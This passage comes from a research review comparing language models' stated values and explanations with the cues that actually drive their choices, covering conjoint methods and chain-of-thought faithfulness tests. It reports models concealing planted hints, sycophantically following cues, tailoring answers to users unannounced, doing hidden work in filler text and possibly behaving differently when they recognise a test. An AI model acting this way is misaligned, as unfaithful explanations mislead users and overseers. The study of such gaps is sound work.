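The higher correlation is good evidence that models can identify some of their strong priorities, but it covers only the comparisons where they stated a preference. Removing the neutral answers also discards information, because "it depends" accurately describes a model that chooses truthfulness in some dilemmas and care in others. A better analysis would check whether values that a model describes as equal also have similar ratings based on its choices.

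The extra options may not explain the whole improvement, because the wording also seems to have changed. Chiu and colleagues asked questions such as which value was more important to the model. In the versions with neutral options, the question was which value should take priority when two conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models about quantities that directly determine a decision instead of using vague value words. The models received information about a patient and either diagnosed a condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. They separately estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. The researchers used the decisions and probabilities to infer how much weight each model gave to avoiding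 a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to a patient being ill. If missing an illness is three times as bad as a false alarm, ruling the illness out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Ruling it out is better, unless deferring has an expected loss below 0.6. If the model's stated ratio is ten instead of three, ruling the illness out would have an expected loss of 2.0, so the stated ratio implies a different decision from the one the model makes. The models' stated ratios tended to exaggerate how bad missed illnesses are relative to false alarms.

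The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model had made, averaged over four medical problems.

| Model | Reported costs | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers appear to have fitted them to the same decisions used to score them. Because there were only three costs to fit, this advantage probably can't explain a difference as large as GPT-5's with minimal reasoning, but it could explain much of Llama's. The score for Llama's reported costs rose to 60%, almost level with the inferred costs, when they were for a specific patient instead of the problem in general.

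High scores may also reflect a very simple policy. In some conditions, models deferred almost every time. An inferred penalty for deferring that is close to zero reproduces this behaviour without weighing missed illnesses against false alarms. A useful baseline would be the score of a rule that always gives the model's most common answer.

The study also tested how well the inferred costs predicted the effect of new instructions. When a prompt told the models which costs to use, the predicted improvement in their decisions correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. When the prompt supplied accurate probabilities instead, the correlation was −0.26, because the models also started acting as if deferral were more costly. The correlations were 0.91 and 0.75 when the researchers refitted the costs to decisions made after the prompts, but those figures don't measure forecasting accuracy. The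 inferred costs describe existing decisions better than the models' reports do, but they don't always carry over to a new prompt.

### Values expressed in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also counted the values that Claude expressed in ordinary use. They analysed 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which users had asked something subjective. A Claude model labelled the values that each response stated or demonstrated, and found 3,307 different ones. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%.

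These percentages resemble mention rates, but they also count values that a response only implies. When Huang and colleagues counted only explicit statements, they found mostly ethical and intellectual principles, such as harm prevention and honesty. Claude stated values more often when it resisted or reframed what the user wanted. A value that shapes many uncontroversial answers may therefore have a low mention rate, because nothing in those conversations prompts Claude to state it.

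Counts like these can show which considerations Claude mentions to users and in which kinds of conversation, but not how much each one affects the advice, because nobody changed the facts to see whether the advice would change. Claude may also mention a value because the user did. In about 20% of the supportive exchanges where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) reduces the problem of echoed values by controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The July study covered 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed 0.24 standard deviations more caution than average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17. Responses were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. These are differences in what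 the responses express, and a warmer assessment of a business plan could still end with the same recommendation. To find out whether the recommendation changes, a researcher would have to submit the same plan in several languages and compare the results.

A model's priorities are easier to infer from conversations in which values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on over 300,000 generated queries that each set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 queries.

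For the study's best-known comparison, however, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus list the values that each model expressed distinctively compared with the others, then counted them. The most common was ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini and efficiency for OpenAI's models. A value that all twelve models weighed heavily would rarely appear in these lists.

The 0-to-6 scores are more useful for ranking. *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, an Alignment Forum post by a researcher named Tim, treats each query as a contest between its two values and adjusts for wording that favoured one side. On queries left out of the analysis, the resulting rankings predicted the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Since a ranking fitted to o4-mini's own answers predicts new ones this poorly, a stated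 ranking is unlikely to do much better.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

The format of the questions probably explains most of the near-zero and negative correlations between value rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, changing only the abstract questions closed more than half of the gap between the original correlation and a perfect one. *STONIC* (2026), which had models endorse values separately and then choose between them in conflicts, also found some consistency. Endorsements predicted later choices and passed every check in 10 model configurations, while another 7 failed at least one check and 18 lacked usable data.

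Nobody has established how high the correlation could be if a model's stated ranking matched its priorities exactly. Researchers could find out with a simulation like Cash and Oppenheimer's. They would simulate a model that always follows its stated ranking in the 3,000 dilemmas, then calculate Elo ratings from its choices. Because each action can involve several values, the ranking based on those ratings would probably differ from the stated one.

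Such a simulation would also help explain another result from Mahajan and colleagues. They gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. This rarely raised the correlation and often lowered it, especially in Claude models. The models may not have followed the instruction, or the dilemmas may be a poor way to recover a ranking even from a model that follows it.

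Some of the mismatch does seem to come from the models themselves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave models a questionnaire about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too often, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' actual responses. The models' answers were consistent across repeated runs, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. The main exception was verbosity, at 0.40. Forced choices between abstract values can't explain this result, although the result concerns style more than values.

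The diagnostic costs are better evidence of a real gap between the priorities models describe and those they act on, because the reports and the decisions concern the same quantities. The costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning implied only 24% of its decisions. Neutral answers or ambiguous value labels can't explain this mismatch. GPT-5 may have reported the costs a doctor should use rather than the ones it used, but either way the report would mislead a user who relied on it.

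## What can create a false gap or hide a real one

An experiment's choice of levels, its averaging, its coding of explanations and random error can each create a false gap between a model's account and its behaviour, or hide a real one.

### The options in the experiment

A cue's measured effect depends on the range of levels tested. In the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, a top price of $189 instead of $249 would have cut the effect of price from 30.0 to 21.4 percentage points and its importance share from about 34% to 27%, if the other effects had stayed the same. Guest rating is even more sensitive to the range. Going from 3.9 to 4.3 had an effect of only 10.1 points, compared with 31.65 for going from 3.9 to 4.7.

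| Levels in the experiment | Share of guest rating | Share of price | Share of eco-certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 36% | 34% | 13% |
| Top price of $189 | 40% | 27% | 15% |
| Top rating of 4.3 | 15% | 45% | 17% |

When the top rating is 4.3, guest rating drops from the most important cue to the third. A model's answer that guest rating matters most would then look wrong, although it would have been right over the full range of ratings.

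Converting the effects into money doesn't solve the problem. Baig and colleagues calculate that a top rating is worth $126 a night, which spreads the price effect evenly over the whole $120 range. But a hotel lost 21.4 points over the first $60 and only 8.7 over the next $60. If every dollar had the same effect as in the first $60, a top rating would be worth about $89.

Experimenters can take the levels of each attribute from options that users face, report the effect of each step between levels, and state the range when they ask the model for its weights, because a model asked only "how important is price?" has to assume one. However, no range is correct for every user. Someone comparing hotels on one street will see a narrower range of prices than someone comparing hotels across a city, so price should determine fewer of the first person's choices.

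The competing options could also change the weights. In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) had people rank two, four or six profiles to test the assumption that the other profiles in a set don't affect how people order a given pair. Violation rates stayed below 25% even with six profiles, and leaving out the violators barely changed the average marginal component effects (AMCEs). Language models may behave differently, but a researcher can easily test this by having a model rank two jobs, adding a third, and counting how often the order of the first two reverses.

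### Effects that cancel out, and vetoes

Suppose the option to work from home makes a model 20 points more likely to recommend a job to a parent of young children, and 20 points less likely to recommend it to a graduate who wants to meet people in a new city. If the experiment has equal numbers of each type of user, the average effect is zero. The model's explanations might correctly mention working from home in most cases, but the rules in the job-advice specification would classify working from home as an uninfluential mention. The equivalence test would reinforce this error by confirming that the average effect is close to zero.

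In a milder case from the hotel audit, the average penalty for belonging to a chain was equivalent to charging about $7 more a night, but it was $16.50 for the couple who cared about sustainability and undetectable for the business traveller.

Averaging over all users can also hide a veto that applies to only a few of them. A model that recommends restaurants might rule out any that use peanuts when the user has an allergy, and ignore peanuts otherwise. If half the restaurants use peanuts and the model chooses between two at a time, using peanuts lowers a restaurant's chance of being recommended by 50 points for allergic users. If 4% of users are allergic, the average effect is 2 points. An analyst who set a threshold of 5 points for the average effect would not notice if the model failed to mention peanuts to allergic users.

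Researchers can find both problems by estimating the effects separately for each kind of user, or by looking for options that the model never recommends. But seven cues can interact in 21 pairs and 35 sets of three. Few experiments have enough data to test all these interactions, and some will look significant by chance. Researchers can use a flexible statistical model to search for interactions that nobody predicted. In the hiring experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, such a model fitted only slightly better than a weighted sum. But a good overall fit can't rule out a rare veto, because rare cases contribute little to the fit.

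### The dispute over AMCEs

Political scientists disagree about what an AMCE reveals when preferences differ. Suppose that election candidates vary on three two-level attributes, one of which is whether they served in the army. A third of voters always choose a veteran over a non-veteran. The other two thirds slightly prefer non-veterans, but use this only to break ties on the other two attributes. If all levels are equally common, army service raises a candidate's chances by 50 points among the first group and lowers them by 12.5 points among the rest. The AMCE is

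(50 − 12.5 − 12.5) / 3 = +8.3 points

although two thirds of voters prefer non-veterans.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, prove that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference even when every voter is rational. They therefore object to the common practice of reading AMCEs as majority preferences, and show how to calculate bounds on the share of people who prefer a feature.

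In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) reply that an AMCE measures how a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, so it has to combine the direction of people's preferences with their strength. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, but handedness would change very few votes. The researchers also say that typical conjoint experiments collect too few choices from each person to estimate how many people prefer a feature.

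*Why AMCE Misleads When Studying Preferences in Forced‑Choice Conjoint Experiments* summarizes Ganter's objection that AMCEs mix preferences with the make-up of the options. This happened in the invented job example, where the AMCE of the employer's ethics doubled because every offer had high pay.

The right quantity depends on the question. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) suits an auditor who wants to know how often a model will recommend chain hotels. It can't show that most models, or one model in most cases, prefer independent hotels. A researcher can measure that directly in a language model by presenting thousands of pairs that are identical except for one cue.

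The dispute also matters when comparing AMCEs with mention rates. A cue that strongly affects a few recommendations can have the same AMCE as one that slightly affects many, but accurate explanations might mention the second far more often. A fairer comparison is between the number of cases in which each cue was the strongest influence and the number of explanations that mention it. This relies on the fitted equation to identify the strongest influence, and near-ties can still exaggerate the mismatch, as they did in Freedman and Toni's experiment.

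### From a cue to a value

In a model's recommendations, a high price may count against a hotel because the user would spend more, but it may also count in the hotel's favor as a sign of quality. The estimated weight on price is the sum of the two effects.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show that a model can infer several unstated details from a price. They had the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini play a shopper deciding whether to buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. When they raised the price and asked the model to fill in other details, it also gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained before the product expired. In a survey of about 1,000 people, demand fell as the price rose, but the model's demand first rose and then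 fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

Stating the inferred fact outright can separate the two effects. In a hypothetical example, a model chooses between a $129 hotel and a $249 hotel that are otherwise identical.

| Information about quality | Chooses $129 hotel | Chooses $249 hotel | Effect of the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 45% | −10 points |
| Inspectors found them equally good | 65% | 35% | −30 points |

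When the prompt rules out a difference in quality, the hotel loses 30 points for its higher price. Without that information, the higher price also suggests better quality, which adds back 20 points, so the hotel loses only 10. If the model said that saving money was very important, its account would look exaggerated next to the 10-point loss and reasonable next to the 30-point loss.

The same method would help explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash marked down the freelancers who charged too little. If the penalty disappeared once the profiles stated that everyone had passed the same skills test, the model had probably been treating a low rate as a sign of inexperience.

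However, adding a fact to the prompt can change the decision by drawing attention to that fact. Gui and Toubia point out that shoppers may not think about a competitor's price unless someone mentions it. Describing the shopper in more detail brought the model's demand closer to people's but didn't fully correct it. They recommend instead telling the model how the experiment works, including how the price varies, which improved the simulations in every model they tested. That makes sense when the model stands in for people, but in an audit it could remove behaviour that the auditor needs to measure, because real users don't tell an adviser that the prices are random.

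In longer texts, changing one cue can also change others. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of texts, including CVs, from explicit rules about which facts influence which. When they changed one fact, they also updated the facts that depended on it and kept everything else fixed. If the rules make experience depend on education, for example, changing a candidate's education can also change their work history. The model's response to the whole change is the *total effect* of education. Its response to a change in the education line alone is the *direct effect*. Education can have a large total effect by changing experience, so an explanation that mentions only experience could still be right. The total effect is only as realistic as the researchers' rules, though.

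Even if a high price counts against a hotel after the prompt has ruled out every difference in quality, that result doesn't fully identify a value. The model might be protecting the user's budget, objecting to overcharging or repeating a habit from its training. Claims about gaps are therefore safer when they refer to cues such as price rather than values such as thrift.

### What a mention means

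An explanation can reasonably leave out an important cue. If two jobs pay the same, pay can't be why the model prefers one of them, however much weight it gives to money. Researchers can allow for this by calculating the mention rate only over cases where the cue favoured the recommended option.

Counting every mention of an attribute as praise for it can also exaggerate the gap. One model in the hotel audit mentioned brand in 55% of its explanations, but only about 48% of the hotels recommended across all the models belonged to a chain. Unless this model recommended chains more often than the average model did, some of those mentions must have been about a hotel's independence or about hotels the model had rejected.

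Explanations may also repeat what the user asked for. The couple in the hotel audit said that sustainability mattered to them, so a model might mention an eco-certificate to acknowledge the request. Baig and colleagues also ran 297 choices with a neutral request that described no traveller. Comparing the mention rates with and without the description would show how much the description affects the explanations. The analyst would have to compare the weights too, because they also depend on the user. The certificate was worth $65 a night in choices for the couple and $37 in choices for the family.

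A tactful explanation can omit a reason that affected the recommendation. A model might steer someone away from an expensive flat because of their low income but mention only the long commute. Asking directly whether income mattered might reveal this reason, but the answer would no longer represent the explanations users normally see.

A reason can also accurately describe an impression rather than a cue. In the PRISM data on people's ratings of AI responses, Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons for choosing a response were more closely related to how they perceived it than to its measurable features. People also tended to perceive longer responses as more factual and informative. Someone who chose a response "because it was informative" might be right about their impression without realizing that length contributed to it. Similarly, a model that recommends a hotel as "the best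 value" may be referring to both its price and its rating, and the researcher has to decide which to count.

Coding errors alone can create a gap. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that really contain the reason, and *recall* is the share of texts containing the reason that get flagged. Chen and colleagues checked their rules that detect requests for shorter or longer responses against an independent coder's reading of 222 texts. Precision was 0.77 for shorter and 0.75 for longer, but recall was only 0.22 and 0.18. The rules missed many indirect requests, such as requests for more examples.

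The real mention rate is

real rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

Suppose the rules flag 8% of a model's explanations as mentioning the commute, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.20. The real rate is 0.08 × 0.75 / 0.20, or 30%. An analyst who treats a factor as unmentioned when its flagged rate is below 10% would wrongly report that the explanations omit the commute.

Hand-coding a sample of both flagged and unflagged explanations makes this correction possible, but the result may be imprecise. Chen and colleagues' 95% interval for recall on requests for shorter responses ran from 0.12 to 0.56, which would put the real rate in the example anywhere from 11% to 50%. Models' explanations of hotel choices are probably easier to code because they tend to reuse words from the hotel descriptions. Baig and colleagues also had a separate language model code the reasons, and this produced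 the same order of cues as the keyword count. That makes the rankings more credible, but both methods could still miss the same indirect mentions.

### Random error

Random error in the weights lowers the correlation between them even when the model's account is accurate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of estimated weights × reliability of reported weights)

*Reliability* is how well two separate measurements of the same thing would correlate. If the true correlation is 0.90 and the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.70 and 0.60, the observed correlation is 0.90 × √(0.70 × 0.60), or 0.58. Someone who didn't correct for reliability would conclude that the model's reports of its weights were only moderately accurate.

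To estimate the reliabilities, a researcher can calculate the weights from each of two random halves of the choices and collect the model's reports in two batches. Each half has less data than the full set, so the correlation between halves, r, understates the full set's reliability, which is 2r / (1 + r). Dividing the observed correlation between weights and reports by the square root of the product of their reliabilities then estimates the true correlation.

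The correction can overestimate the true correlation. If the day-to-day correlations in Cash and Oppenheimer's first study serve as the reliabilities, the observed correlation of 0.54 becomes 0.54 / √(0.47 × 0.76), or 0.90, which would mean that people knew their weights almost perfectly. But this treats every change between the two days as error. If someone really cared more about commuting on the second day and reported it, the correction overstates how well they knew their weights. When reliabilities are this low, small errors in them also greatly change the corrected correlation, which can even exceed 1.

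Careless or arbitrary choices shrink AMCEs as well. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published conjoint studies and showed people their first pair of options again after five tasks. On average, people made the same choice only 77% of the time. If mistakes are equally likely whatever the options are, then

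observed AMCE = true AMCE × √(2 × agreement − 1)

where agreement is the share of repeated choices that match. At 77%, the multiplier is 0.73, so a true effect of 20 points appears as about 15.

This could explain part of the finding that models share people's preferences but hold them more strongly. The repeat rates in the life-story experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues, 74% for people and about 92% for GPT-5.4, give multipliers of 0.69 and 0.92. Even if the model and the people had the same preferences, the model's AMCEs would be about a third larger. The difference may be somewhat smaller, because some people could have changed their minds in the four weeks between their answers.

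The multiplier is the same for every cue, so on average this kind of error doesn't change the importance shares or rankings within one model, but it does make them harder to estimate. Clayton and colleagues found that people's error rate hardly depended on the options, but a model might be consistent on easy choices and erratic on close ones.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a choice reflects the cues. A model that always picks the first option will make the same choice every time if the order stays the same, so it helps to swap the two options when repeating a task, as Clayton and colleagues did.

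### Wording and context

The weights in the hotel audit were stable across wordings. Over nine versions of the request, the standard deviation of each effect was at most 1.5 percentage points. Presenting the hotels as web-search results instead of cards changed no effect by more than 1.3 points.

Changes in context can matter much more. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium option and a plainer one. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than for a practical purpose. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase increased the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account increased it by 36%.

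An adviser has good reason to weigh values differently for a special occasion. If the choices concern treats but the researcher asks about shopping in general, the weights the model reports can therefore differ from those estimated from its choices, even if both are accurate. Using the same context for the choices and the question avoids this, but the result then applies only to that context.

### Models that recognize a test

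Two job offers that neatly list the same seven attributes look more like an experiment than a request for advice. A model that recognizes this might choose more even-handedly than it would for a real user. If it also describes itself as even-handed, its description will match its choices in the experiment and hide the real gap between that description and its usual choices. The experiment can also create a false gap if the model chooses more even-handedly than usual but accurately describes how it usually chooses.

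Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o and some other models responded very little to demographic details in generated texts such as CVs. They suggest developers may have trained the models to ignore these details. It would be good if the models also ignored them in ordinary use, but a small effect in an obvious test of discrimination can't establish that they do.

Researchers can rewrite some of the cases as ordinary messages, with the cues scattered among irrelevant details, and see whether the weights change. They can also check whether the weights differ when the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Neither check is conclusive, because a more natural message also changes how noticeable each cue is, and a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Gui and Toubia's remedy of explaining the experiment to the model makes the problem of test recognition worse, which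 is another reason to avoid it in audits.

### Behaviour outside the experiment

For people, the best-known check of conjoint experiments against real decisions comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by referendum. In 2015, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared the votes with conjoint experiments on similar people, using the applicant characteristics that voters had read about. The effects of these characteristics matched well, and most closely when people compared two applicants side by side. This is strong evidence that a conjoint experiment can predict real decisions when it closely resembles them.

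Evidence on language models is more mixed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Preferences fitted to these choices predicted 94% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

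If the models were motivated by their preferences, they should have written better when a win would fund an outcome they preferred. Judges who didn't know the outcome chose that version 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since urging them to make an effort produced the better version 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some outcomes, and when a win would fund something harmful, their version beat one with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time.

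This result is a good reason not to treat fitted preferences as general motives. It is less of a problem for studies of advice, because recommending an option is much closer to choosing one than writing a better essay is. According to Zhou and Ackerman, earlier work by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

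Even preferences estimated from one kind of choice can imperfectly predict another kind. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences estimated from separate questions to predict the final round of several games, when models had no future moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

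An experiment may also cover only part of what an adviser does. Baig and colleagues gave models five hotels to choose from, but a travel assistant may first search for hotels and then ask follow-up questions. A cue with little weight in the final choice could still matter if it determines which hotels the assistant finds.

The most direct check would be to take real requests for advice, change one fact in each, and see whether the recommendations change as often as the estimated weights predict. This would keep the details that invented profiles leave out. But facts in real requests tend to be correlated, so changing one may produce a request that no user would make, such as one about a senior job with an entry-level salary.

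## Reasoning-faithfulness tests and how they compare with cue weights

Most research on whether models explain their answers truthfully uses tests rather than estimates of cue weights. Researchers add a hint to a question, alter the model's written reasoning or edit one fact, then check whether the reasoning fits the effect on the answer. Researchers can use these tests to examine a single answer more closely than they could with average weights, but each test detects only some kinds of mismatch.

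### Planted hints

In a planted-hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the prompt arranged the options so that the correct answer was always the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their chains of thought, the models justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

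*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment in March with more explicit versions of the same hints. Twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered 498 questions from two academic tests. The table shows how often each hint led a model to switch to the hinted wrong answer, and how often the reasoning then acknowledged the hint.

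| Hint | What the model saw | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag containing an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer obtained through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |
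| Visual pattern | The hinted answer in first place | 186 | Left out |

Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained only 7% of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that models now disclose more of what influences them.

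The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 switches in three ways. Searching for telltale words found acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the unclear cases raised the rate to 82.6%. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7% under a stricter standard that required the reasoning to depend on the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% with the word search and panel but 53.9% with the single judge. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer.

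Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, because any change to a prompt can alter an answer, and some altered answers will happen to match the hint. Moving the hinted option to first place produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches after consistency hints were also accidental, the models were right not to cite the hint in those cases, and the acknowledgment rate for the remaining switches would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Asking each question several times with and without the hint would give a better estimate.

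The final answer users see may also differ from the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but the models were prompted to select exactly one option, so many final answers may have been too short to explain anything. A test on ordinary requests for advice would be more informative, because users expect reasons when they ask for advice.

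### Hints about what the user wants

A professor's opinion on a science question is very different from the information that usually affects advice. In August, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used cues closer to this information in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* by planting signs of the user's own outlook, such as liberal or conservative politics. Fifteen open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, then answered questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees.

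The researchers varied two things about the cue. It could be part of the user's message or come from a tool, as when an assistant looks up the user's emails. It could also be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as the emails themselves, from which the model had to infer them. Gema and colleagues then looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user, because reasoning can mention a preference without saying that it will act on it. Their main measure is

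unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference, and the decision to do so appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers follow the preference without stating that decision.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. Unstated adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this difference in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated adoption rose for cues in the user's message.

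These figures probably overstate how often models tailored answers without saying so. Each preference had two sides, so an answer that ignored the cue could still match it, and only 43% to 58% of answers did match. Gema and colleagues left out cases where the model had already taken a firm position without the cue, which reduces coincidental matches but doesn't eliminate them. A cue-weight analysis would measure how much the cue changed the answers by comparing responses to the same question when the user seemed liberal and when the user seemed conservative.

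### Altering the written reasoning

Besides planting hints to test what the reasoning mentions, a researcher can alter the reasoning itself and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with dots.

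In one question, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, which shows that its answer depended on the written calculation.

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions this example comes from, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning *post hoc* if the answer was already determined before the model wrote the reasoning.

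Post hoc reasoning can be accurate. If a model always prefers the better-paid job, deleting its reasoning won't change the recommendation, but "this job pays more" is still the right explanation. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models usually depended less on their written reasoning. Those models may have been able to answer the questions without it, so the finding doesn't show that they misdescribed their reasons.

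In 2023, replacing the model's reasoning with dots brought no gain in accuracy over answering immediately, so the model didn't seem to be using the extra text for hidden calculation. But when *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave newer models meaningless filler text before they answered, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. Some current models can therefore do useful work that their written reasoning doesn't show.

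Tests that alter the reasoning often disagree with planted-hint tests. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied both kinds of test to three small models, including Llama 3.2 3B. The planted-hint test classified the reasoning as unfaithful for at least 80% of the hint-driven answers. But that reasoning still affected some of the answers, even though it never mentioned the hint. When the researchers replaced it with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings and in 60% of cases in one.

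Zaman and Srivastava tested how much a hint acts through a model's written reasoning by swapping the reasoning between versions of a question with and without the hint. In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with no hint and its original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 30%, so the hint has a *direct effect* of 20 percentage points. Removing the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 45%, so the *indirect effect* through the reasoning is 35 points. The hint therefore acts mainly by changing what the model writes.

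In the experiments, the professor's opinion had both direct and indirect effects. The direct effect was usually larger when a tag gave the answer, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option. The squares, the subtler hint, therefore seem to have worked mostly by changing the reasoning. In these cases the reasoning was a cause of the answer, but someone reading it still wouldn't know why it favoured that option.

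Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. As evidence, they sampled it repeatedly and measured how often at least one attempt mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor's opinion as the hint, the rate was nearly 90% with 16 attempts. However, more attempts always raise this rate as long as a mention is possible. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of attempts has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, but a user who reads one explanation would usually not see it mentioned.

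The study also used a language model to detect mentions, which it did with only 36% precision and 31% recall. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

### Editing one concept in the question

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the ordinary facts of a case matter, which the other two approaches do not. It does this by changing one concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages. It is the closest of the three to cue weights because it compares each concept's effect on the answer with how often explanations cite that concept.

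In one example, GPT-3.5 judged which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time and the man 26%. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

The *causal effect* of a concept is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Gu and colleagues used to compare models' principles with their choices. Here it compares the model's answers to the edited and original questions, and the researchers average it over all the edits to that concept. For gender in the nursing example, the effect is

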